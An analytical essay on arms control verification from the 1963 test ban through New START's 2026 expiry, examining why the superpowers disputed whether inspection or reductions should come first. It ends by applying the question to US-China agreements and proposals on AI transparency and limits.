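Between 1963 and 1987 Washington and Moscow reached three narrower agreements without settling whether inspection or reductions should come first. The 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT agreements set limits that each government could check without sending inspectors into the other's territory. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and let inspectors watch their destruction. New START, which expired in February 2026, later let inspectors count warheads on missiles both sides kept.

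| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked it | When inspectors came | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each side's own instruments | Never | Underground tests |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range ballistic missiles | Satellites and other national means | Never | Warheads, accuracy, mobile missiles, bombers |
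| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, cut to zero | Inspectors and national means | With the cuts, and for ten years after them | Missiles at sea or on aircraft, long-range missiles, warheads |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers, and their launchers | Data exchanges, inspectors and national means | Before the limits took full effect | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage |

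### The test ban: three inspections or seven

Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the air by collecting the radioactive debris that drifts across their borders, but a well-contained underground test leaves them little to detect except a tremor. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. Distant seismographs can often pick up this difference in a large event, but in a small one it is lost in the background vibration.

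American officials believed in 1963 that seismic signals alone would leave a significant number of underground events unidentified, according to a once-secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). They wanted the right to visit the sites of some of these events each year. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were good enough.

The Western draft treaty of April 1961 had called for 20 inspections a year. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three as a political concession, along with three automatic seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers. On 1 April 1963, the United States and Britain reduced their demand to seven inspections and seven stations. The Soviet Union refused to raise its offer, and the bargaining stopped.

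The agency's later estimates show roughly how much the four extra inspections would have added. In 1965 the agency thought that a good seismic network would fail to identify about nine events a year above magnitude 4.5. Seven inspections would cover all but two of these, and three would cover a third. But detection was improving quickly, and in July 1965 the agency judged that three inspections a year would do as much as seven would have done in 1963. Its director, William Foster, had already suggested that Washington consider accepting two or three if Moscow renewed the offer.

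Moscow withdrew its offer to allow a few inspections after the 1963 treaty was signed. When Adlai Stevenson proposed technical discussions in April 1965, the Soviet delegate refused, saying that the obstacles were political. That July, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that any tests the Soviet Union could hide would normally be too small to affect the military balance. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed in August. They thought that secret tests could shift the balance and that a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would have a reason to request an inspection if no instrument had recorded a test. They were right about what inspectors could find, so the remaining dispute was over how much an undetected test would matter.

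The treaty of 5 August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where the Western powers had already offered to accept a ban without inspectors. As the agency later put it, the treaty in effect banned the tests that the United States could detect unilaterally. The monitoring instruments were already running before the limit was agreed, and the treaty provided for no inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union both went on testing underground.

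Foster also proposed extending the ban without a quota, with inspections only where a government suspected an underground test. That government would first ask for information. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could demand an inspection, and if the other side refused, it could leave the treaty. An accused government could clear itself by inviting international inspectors. The State Department liked the idea's political advantages but was not sure that Moscow would accept it.

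### SALT: counting launchers from orbit

The secret American study of August 1962 had found that intelligence could probably check declarations about fixed launching sites, but was much less able to judge how many missiles a country had. Missile silos take a long time to dig, cannot move and are visible to satellites, but missiles can be stored in warehouses and their warheads are hidden under nose cones. The agreement that the two governments reached on 26 May 1972 in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, fitted the study's finding closely because it limited launchers.

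The *Interim Agreement* (1972) was to last five years. It barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and allowed either side to add launchers on submarines only if it dismantled the same number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
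| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

To reach 710, for example, the Americans would have had to give up 54 old land-based launchers.

Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", which meant satellites and other tools that work from outside a country. Each promised not to interfere with the other's tools or deliberately conceal things from them. The promise not to conceal had a gap, because neither side had to change its existing construction practices. The American delegation said separately that it considered it important to apply the ban on concealment to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

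In 1955 Soviet spokesmen said that aerial photographs would help the American air force choose targets, but by 1972 the Soviet Union was promising not to hide its launchers from American cameras. It had less to protect by then, because satellites were already photographing its territory without permission and a count of launchers now showed it ahead. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that, in a database of verification clauses from 33 treaties, all ten clauses that, like the 1972 promise, prohibit interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties.

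Mobile missiles are the clearest example of what this method could not handle. The Americans wanted to ban land-mobile intercontinental missiles because limits on them would be so hard to verify. The Soviet delegation replied that a freeze should not apply to these missiles because neither side had any, and it also opposed banning them in any later agreement. Six days before the signing, the Americans withdrew the proposal. They declared that they would consider deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this unilateral statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

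There were also no limits on warheads or missile accuracy. This mattered because both countries were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, firing all 100 destroys 50 silos and leaves the attacker with no missiles. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and have 33 left. Satellite photographs would show 100 launchers on each side in both cases.

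Verification was not the only reason the negotiators did not limit warheads. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, the United States was ahead in warheads, multiple-warhead technology and accuracy, and the higher Soviet launcher numbers compensated for that lead. A limit on warheads would have required the Americans to give up an advantage they wanted to keep. The negotiators did try to restrain larger missiles indirectly by barring each side from enlarging the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, a limit that satellites could check. But the two delegations could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile.

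According to the same history, the compensation did not last long. Soviet engineers put multiple warheads on missiles that could lift more than American ones, and by 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, feared that a couple of hundred of them could destroy the American land-based force in a surprise attack. American officials disagreed about the danger. The Joint Chiefs thought in 1972 that such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and analysts at the National Security Council pointed out that American submarines could still retaliate. The history also reports the criticism that SALT made the arms race worse, because governments that could no longer dig new silos could still put more capable missiles in the existing ones.

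### The INF Treaty: inspectors and a total ban

In 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* records that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had worried Western Europe most, in May 1991.

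Satellites had been enough to count silos, but the SS-20 was a mobile missile carried by truck. A former inspector argues in The American Conservative that satellite images were too imprecise to deter cheating and that only people on the ground could make up for this. The article lists five kinds of inspection: baseline inspections to check the declared numbers at the start, inspections to watch the missiles being eliminated, close-out inspections to confirm that a site had stopped its banned work, visits at short notice, and permanent posts at the gates of two factories.

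The baseline visits took 60 days. American teams carried out 114 inspections at 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Washington got the count of existing weapons that McCloy had asked Khrushchev for in 1961. Moscow could accept the count more easily because every missile on the list was due for destruction, so its location would soon be useless to an enemy.

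A total ban also made the later inspections simpler, because after May 1991 even one banned missile was a violation. The Soviet draft of 1962 had the same advantage, but it would have left an honest government with no missiles to deter one that cheated. The 1987 treaty left both countries with thousands of warheads on long-range missiles, so a government that hid 20 SS-20s would have taken a large political risk for very little military gain.

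### The inspectors at the factory gates

The permanent posts were at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet town near the Urals, and at Magna in Utah. No earlier arms control agreement had put a weapons factory under inspection 24 hours a day, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that nobody on either side had experience of it. Almost every right was reciprocal, so the Americans had to allow at Magna nearly everything they demanded at Votkinsk.

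The first Soviet team, 22 men under Colonel Anatoly Samarin, reached Utah on 2 July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They watched a plant owned by Hercules, a private company that had worked on the Pershing II missile. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander 2012) describes them painstakingly inspecting every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. American escorts went everywhere with them. General Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, told the local press that the escorts would make sure the inspectors did "what they have to, but no more".

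The Americans at Votkinsk had a harder job. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the Soviet Union could keep. The first stages of the two looked much alike, so the inspectors had to check the SS-25s to make sure that they were not SS-20s. In 1961 Zorin had called this kind of inspection of permitted weapons legalized espionage. The Soviet Union now allowed it at one gate, under escort, in exchange for the same right in Utah. About 30 Americans lived beside the factory, and the mission lasted 13 years.

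Under the INF Treaty, inspections accompanied the reductions and continued for a decade after they were finished. It is hard to know how much of the treaty's success came from its design. Soviet leaders had resisted on-site inspection until the 1980s, so the same treaty would probably have failed under earlier leaders. The ban also had wide gaps. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and each country could remove the warheads before destroying its missiles and keep the nuclear material. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

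### New START and its expiry

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers. Inspections began in 2011, and the two countries had until February 2018 to meet the limits. Inspectors routinely checked the weapons each country kept, as they had under START, an earlier treaty on long-range weapons.

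New START checked warhead numbers by sampling. Each side declared how many warheads sat on each missile, and the other chose a missile at short notice and inspected it. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that their number had to remain evident. This let inspectors count warheads, which satellites could not do in 1972, without learning much else. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two countries still got most of their information from national technical means and used inspections and data exchanges to confirm it.

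The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended both inspections and data exchanges, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. The treaty's limits remained for three more years, with no on-site inspections to verify them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed the previous September that both countries keep to its central limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. In February, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. That leaves, at most, an informal limit with no agreed inspection.

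The promise not to interfere with satellites lapsed too, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) warns that analysts may now suspect an attack when a warning satellite fails. It also quotes Michael Elliott, who represented the American Joint Chiefs in the New START talks. He expects that without inspections, intelligence estimates of Russian forces will span a wider range, and cautious commanders will ask for more weapons as a result. By some estimates, the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads within a decade.

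There is little to replace any of this. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. *Inspections Without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes "cooperative technical means", which would let the two countries verify limits without sending inspectors to each other's bases.

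The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long held that the United States and Russia must make deep nuclear cuts before it joins such talks. Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition before the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Donald Trump said that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

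Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called for something simpler in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries, along with Britain and France, would stop enlarging their arsenals, especially their long-range missiles and bombers, and would promise not to add warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers, as they did with launchers in 1972, but checking the promise about warheads would again require inspectors.

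## Why each government wanted its order

The agreements of 1963, 1972 and 1987 bypassed the dispute over order, but they do not explain why each government had held to its position for so long. There are four common explanations: Moscow had more to hide, each government wanted to protect the weapons in which it led, both made offers for show, and opponents at home demanded more proof than the other side would give.

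Two American studies from the period are relevant to all four. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) is a study of Khrushchev's policy, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under a contract with the American disarmament agency. *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (Halpern, 1964) is a working paper written for the CIA. Both had to infer Soviet motives from speeches, budgets and weapons, so their conclusions about what Soviet leaders wanted are informed guesses.

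### Secrecy: what inspectors would have found

Inspectors can expose how few weapons a government has, and where it keeps them. In 1960 the Soviet Union had reason to hide both.

That January, Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that the Soviet Union was several years ahead of the United States in mass-producing intercontinental missiles. Halpern calls such claims strategic deception. The Soviet government had apparently decided in 1958 to wait for a better missile rather than deploy its first intercontinental one in quantity, and its long-range forces grew very little until 1962. The table compares Soviet claims with the balance as the two studies reconstruct it.

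| Period | Soviet claim | The balance |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1959 and early 1960 | Years ahead in making missiles | Perhaps more Soviet than American intercontinental missiles on launchers, but far greater American striking power because of its bombers |
| 1961 | Equal in strength | The United States could devastate the Soviet Union and suffer relatively little damage itself |
| 1962 | Superior in the quality of many weapons | A growing American lead, with the first 20 Minuteman missiles ready in December; Soviet submarine missiles were short-range and had to be fired from the surface |

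In July 1961 Khrushchev argued that "with equal strength, there must be equal rights", but his claim of equal strength was a bluff that a count of retained arms would have exposed. In the same month he refused McCloy access to the missile sites.

The Soviet Union had so few missiles that it had to keep their locations secret for the force to survive an attack. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Moscow did not expect a major war soon and thought a small deterrent might be enough.

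The United States also had secrets to protect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a CIA report from 1951, the year Truman proposed his arms census. The report warned that more thorough inspection, while leaving less room for Soviet concealment, would also expose more sensitive American information, and it therefore recommended limits on inspection. But the United States had less to hide than the Soviet Union, since much of what inspectors might have learned about it was already in print.

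A weak democracy can behave similarly. In the early 1930s Britain opposed international inspection partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, so a government need not be communist to refuse inspectors.

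After September 1961, secrecy explains less of the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors. By then American spokesmen were claiming clear superiority and had publicly lowered their estimates of Soviet missile strength. In July 1962 Khrushchev told the American ambassador that Washington knew where his rocket bases were. If secrecy had been the only reason, Moscow should have become much more willing to let inspectors in. Instead, Zorin was still describing checks on retained arms as espionage in 1962.

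Halpern thought secrecy about deployed missiles was becoming "a dispensable commodity", and that Moscow might offer to open missile sites or accept some form of aerial inspection. Tsarapkin had already agreed in March 1963 to inspection of the few missiles left under the Gromyko umbrella, which supports Halpern's view. But Moscow did not accept on-site inspection more generally until the 1980s. Halpern thought it might hold back because Soviet leaders wanted to protect their weapons laboratories, where they hoped to overtake the Americans, and perhaps because they wanted to be able to deploy a new weapon quickly and in secret.

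Secrecy also had a drawback for Moscow. Both studies conclude that the missile bluff spurred the Americans to build more missiles. If inspectors had found only a handful of Soviet missiles in 1960, Washington might have built fewer of its own.

### Strength: who would lose by the first cuts

A state that leads in a weapon gives up more by destroying it than a state that is behind, so it has good reason to demand proof first. The state that is behind gains from an early ban. This fits 1946 very well, when the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, wanted controls first and the Soviet Union, which had none, wanted a ban within three months.

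It also fits the missile plans of the early 1960s. Halpern observed that some Soviet proposals would have abolished weapons that the United States had in large numbers and the Soviet Union hardly had at all. He thought even equal limits would help Moscow, because the United States could otherwise add about 1,000 Minuteman missiles a year.

American officials reasoned the same way in private. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records a discussion among the heads of the agencies that dealt with arms control. The title has no year, but the meeting was probably in 1963, because the participants mention Gromyko's proposals of "last fall", the recent hot line agreement, and Averell Harriman's coming talks in Moscow. The officials were considering a plan to cut long-range missiles and bombers by 50 to 75 per cent in a separate first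 stage.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made four objections:

- The cuts would make the Western nuclear deterrent less credible, especially to the NATO allies.
- They would waste American nuclear superiority without comparable cuts in Soviet conventional forces.
- The inspection was inadequate, particularly for the 50 per cent cut.
- The plan would not reduce the risk of war and might increase it.

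Only one of these was about inspection, so better inspection would not have won him over. He added that Soviet interest in cutting missiles and bombers first automatically made him question whether this was in the American interest. He preferred cutting all types of weapon by 30 per cent, with larger cuts later.

A lead does not always prevent agreement. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. In 1972 the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States in warheads, so both could sign an agreement without feeling that they had given away their strongest weapon.

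This explanation fits conventional arms badly. Washington wanted a careful count and Moscow wanted quick cuts, but the explanation implies the opposite, because Western governments believed that the Soviet army was larger than theirs. Moscow's proposed one-third cut would have kept its lead, which partly explains the mismatch, but in May 1955 Moscow accepted equal ceilings for the largest armies.

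The Soviet draft of 1962 also required more sacrifices from Moscow than a plan designed only for advantage would have. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, it required a larger percentage cut in Soviet troops than in American ones. Moscow would also have given up its lead in submarines, and bringing its troops home might have weakened its hold on Eastern Europe. The balance of forces helps explain which weapons each government wanted to cut, but it explains the order less well, because Washington asked for inspection first both where it was ahead and where it thought it was behind.

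### Propaganda: offers made to be refused

Soviet leaders often announced new positions publicly before taking them to the negotiators, as in the General Assembly speeches of 1959 and 1962. Bloomfield and colleagues add that Khrushchev, while in Finland in 1957, accepted the principle of inspecting a test ban before Zorin could change the Soviet position in the talks. They concluded that the Soviet plan for complete disarmament, even as amended in 1962, was "primarily designed for its propaganda effect rather than ...".

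Washington also made offers it could not easily have carried out. It abandoned its own troop ceilings in 1955 after Moscow accepted them. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, it proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman report that American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had the right to visit sensitive American plants.

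Propaganda can explain why a government makes an extreme offer, but it does not by itself explain the choice of order. If Khrushchev had wanted only applause, he could have offered full inspection from the first day and relied on the West to reject the closure of its bases. Instead, his 1959 programme delayed free access for inspectors until the end, although this made the programme easier to attack. Similarly, the Soviet cables of 1946 show that Stalin added inspection to his proposals under public pressure but kept it inside the Security Council, where he had a veto.

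The Soviet troop cut of 1960 is hard to explain as propaganda alone. In December 1959, a secret session of the party's Central Committee approved cutting the armed forces by one-third, and they shrank to about 3 million by mid-1961, when the Berlin crisis stopped the programme. The announcement had propaganda value, but a government that makes an offer only for show does not usually start to carry it out unilaterally.

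Halpern thought that Soviet interest in disarmament had almost always gone beyond propaganda. He believed that by 1963 Khrushchev preferred a method he called "mutual example", in which each government would decide on its own to cut its forces or budget and invite the other to follow. This avoided inspection, and either side could reverse its cuts without breaking a treaty.

Halpern and the MIT authors disagree less than they seem to. Halpern also found it highly doubtful that any Soviet leader regarded complete disarmament as a serious goal, and the MIT authors also thought Moscow had a real interest in some limited measures. Propaganda therefore explains much of the plans for complete disarmament, but less of the test ban or the troop cuts.

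### Domestic politics and the standard of proof

Both governments had to deal with sceptics at home. Halpern reports that *Red Star*, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, published nothing in favour of the test ban treaty in the days between its initialling and its signing in 1963, while *Pravda*, the party newspaper, praised it constantly. In the same days Marshal Malinovsky, the defence minister, told the navy that the danger of war had not diminished.

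Khrushchev signed the treaty anyway. Bloomfield and colleagues ranked his opponents and supporters at home among the marginal influences on Soviet policy, behind the military balance and relations with the West and China. The Soviet position of 1946 is even harder to explain by domestic politics. The cables show that Stalin himself decided to seek a ban before inspection, and there is no sign that his generals forced this on him.

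The meeting of July 1963 shows how Congress could affect verification without voting on anything. CIA director John McCone expected Soviet declarations to differ from American estimates. To resolve the differences, Washington would have to reveal something about how it had made its estimates, and public and congressional pressure could force it to reveal more. Evidence that was good enough for officials might therefore be unusable in a public argument about whether Moscow was cheating.

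McCone also doubted the evidence. The CIA knew nothing about the Soviets' ability to reload missile launchers and little about their factories. Its methods might stop working, and the Soviets could deceive it. He wanted both sides to agree on a way to verify the weapons that a country kept.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, accepted this for very deep cuts but not for smaller ones. According to the State Department record, he said that a 15 per cent difference either way in the number of missiles was no longer very significant. He thought it might be safe to inspect only the factories and the weapons destroyed for a cut of 30 per cent, and possibly 50 per cent.

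Suppose each side declares 500 missiles and one side hides another 75, or 15 per cent of the declared number. The table shows the hiding side's advantage after each cut.

| Cut in declared missiles | Honest side | Side that hid 75 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 575 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 30 per cent | 350 | 425 | 1.21 to 1 |
| 50 per cent | 250 | 325 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 75 per cent | 125 | 200 | 1.6 to 1 |

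Wiesner's answer is reasonable if an advantage of 1.2 or 1.3 to 1 is tolerable when both sides have hundreds of missiles. Whether it is tolerable cannot be measured with any instrument. William Foster asked why the government could rely on intelligence when it built up its forces but not when it reduced them. McNamara replied that it built with a safety margin of 100 per cent. If planners expected 100 Soviet missiles, they prepared for 200, so a bad estimate did little harm. A treaty that reduced American forces would use up that margin.

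These men worked for the same president and saw much the same intelligence, yet they disagreed about how much proof was enough. Nancy Gallagher, an American political scientist, wrote about such disputes in *The Politics of Verification*, and Coe and Vaynman place her among authors who regard domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. On this view, whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement that depends on how much someone fears cheating, how much they expect to gain from the treaty, and whose support the government needs to ratify it.

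Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic sceptics are such an obstacle only because inspection is dangerous. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was cheating, Washington could demand as much inspection as its most suspicious senator wanted, and Moscow would have no military reason to refuse. This answers the claim that politics alone causes deadlock well, but someone still has to decide how much undetected cheating a state can tolerate.

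### When no level of inspection will do

Coe and Vaynman base their theory on a game between two states. One could arm in secret, and the other wants to know whether it is doing so. An agreement saves both states the cost of an arms race, and the monitoring state can use this saving to reward the other for keeping its promise.

Call the saving S. A secret attempt to arm costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period. If it succeeds, it brings a gain G, and the other state learns of it at once. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay when

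[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and G is 65, the right side is 5.5, and monitoring has to detect an attempt at least half the time. If G is only 38, detecting one attempt in five is enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that G is larger under a ban on all nuclear weapons than under a limit of 100, so a ban requires closer monitoring.

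A state will also refuse monitoring that reveals too much. As inspectors see more, they learn more about where the inspected state keeps its weapons and how well it could defend itself. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would gain more by using this knowledge to attack or rearm than by keeping the agreement.

An agreement with inspectors is possible only if the detection rate needed to deter cheating is no higher than the rate the inspected state can safely allow. If inspectors must detect cheating at least 50 per cent of the time to deter it, and the inspected state becomes unsafe once detection goes above 30 per cent, no level works. If 20 per cent is enough to deter cheating, any level from 20 to 30 per cent works.

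In the model, an agreement is always possible when inspection reveals nothing dangerous, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. Distrust can therefore prevent arms control in this model only if the inspected state also has something to fear from what inspection would reveal.

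Neutral inspectors could in principle remove the danger by reporting only whether a state had complied. The International Disarmament Organization of the 1962 drafts might have done this, but only if both governments trusted it to keep their other secrets. Later events in Iraq show why they might not have. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to Saddam Hussein's fear that the inspections would help the Americans overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

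### The two limits in 1962 and 1972

Coe and Vaynman do not analyse the 1962 drafts, but the drafts fit their model well. The percentages in this table are only illustrative.

| Case | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most the inspected state can safely allow | Detection without inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962, all missiles abolished in the first stage | 80% | 30% | 10% | No agreement |
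| 1962, a 30 per cent cut, by McCone's standard | 50% | 30% | 10% | No agreement |
| The same cut, by Wiesner's standard | 20% | 30% | 10% | Agreement with limited inspection |
| 1972, a freeze on fixed launchers | 50% | Does not arise | 80% | Agreement without inspectors |

Under the Soviet plan of March 1962, a state that hid 20 missiles would have had a monopoly after 21 months, so the plan needed very thorough inspection to be safe. The Soviet Union could accept only limited inspection, since it had few missiles and kept them at military sites with other secrets. The American zones were an attempt to make more inspection acceptable by showing inspectors only part of the country at a time. The Gromyko umbrella reduced the amount of inspection needed, because a state with some lawful missiles had less to fear from hidden ones.

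Wiesner's suggestion came closest to bringing the two limits together, because Moscow had already agreed to inspection of missile factories and missile destruction. Wiesner wanted to change the American treaty outline accordingly, but the meeting ended with only a request for draft instructions for Harriman. Even if Washington had adopted the idea, the governments would still have had to settle their dispute over foreign bases, and Moscow would have had to accept a gradual reduction.

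The limits also move as disarmament proceeds. The lower limit rises because each hidden missile counts for more. The upper limit may rise too, since a state with fewer lawful weapons has fewer to expose. This is the Soviet argument that inspection should grow with disarmament. It is sound unless the lower limit rises first, as it would have under the Soviet plan of March 1962.

Satellites counted the launchers limited by the 1972 agreement, so neither side had to risk admitting inspectors. The satellites did not need to detect every violation, because a few extra launchers would have made little difference when each side had more than 1,000. Coe and Vaynman compare the agreement with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile forces, and they attribute the different outcome to satellites. Satellites were probably necessary, but the Soviet Union had also grown stronger. A freeze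 in 1964 would have kept it behind the United States, while the 1972 freeze left it ahead in launchers. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from that of greater Soviet strength.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty raised the upper limit by how they designed the inspections. The Americans gave up "anytime, anywhere" access in favour of an inspection post at the factory gate, and developed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted type.

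Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger. According to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly affect the balance of power. If a new judgement can move the upper limit this far, one can easily explain any success or failure afterwards by assuming the right limits. The model is most convincing where documents show what officials feared before they decided. For Moscow in 1962, there is little such evidence beyond Khrushchev's conversations with McCloy and Thompson.

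## Proposals for ordering AI transparency and AI limits

The United States and China now face a similar question about whether transparency or limits should come first for advanced AI. Transparency here means telling other states facts about AI development, such as chip holdings, training runs, test results or incidents. Limits are binding restrictions on what AI systems a country may build, how much computing power it may use, or how it may deploy what it builds. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to a little of each, without making transparency conditional on limits or limits conditional on transparency.

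### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official talks date from a May 2026 summit in Beijing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States issued no matching statement. In September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

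Presidents Trump and Xi took up the idea in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

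The November follow-up produced few visible results. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports a speech in which Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. He described the channel as one the two governments were still setting up. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen, Bessent listed the trip's achievements and announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

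The agreement is public only through Bessent's account, and his wording varied. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first speaks of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. An automatic air defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

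| Step | Kind of measure | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Transparency, though neither side has to disclose any particular fact | Who comes and what they say |
| Incident channel | Transparency | Perhaps the details of an incident that a government reports, but not whether it reports them all |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Limit | Almost nothing |

The Shenzhen understanding sets a limit that each country must trust the other to keep. A satellite can photograph a missile launch, but it cannot show whether an officer or a computer program chose the target. In 1963 Washington and Moscow banned only the nuclear tests that their own instruments could detect, whereas Trump and Xi seem to have started with a rule that no instrument can check. Gromyko's convention of 1946 also left each government to police itself, but it would have required the United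 States to give up its bombs. The new understanding requires neither country to give up anything it is known to have, which probably made it easier to accept.

### Building the means of checking first

Twelve authors from Chinese, American and British institutions published a paper through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) propose turning broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. They discuss three complementary ways to do this, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also want the United States and China to develop verification methods in a way both trust, to prepare for more capable systems that may need stronger measures.

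This puts transparency first, although more cautiously than Truman did in 1951. Truman wanted a census of all weapons before any cuts, whereas Shih and her colleagues want research on how to check specific promises. This research would expose less than a census, so governments could agree to it more easily, but it would also commit nobody to a limit. If it went on for years and no limit followed, it could draw a new form of the Soviet complaint about Open Skies, that Washington wanted control without disarmament.

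*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why some limits have to wait. It estimates which agreements governments could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Governments could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but they probably could after the five years. The report rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" later. By this estimate, the two presidents chose one of the hardest subjects to verify for their first limit.

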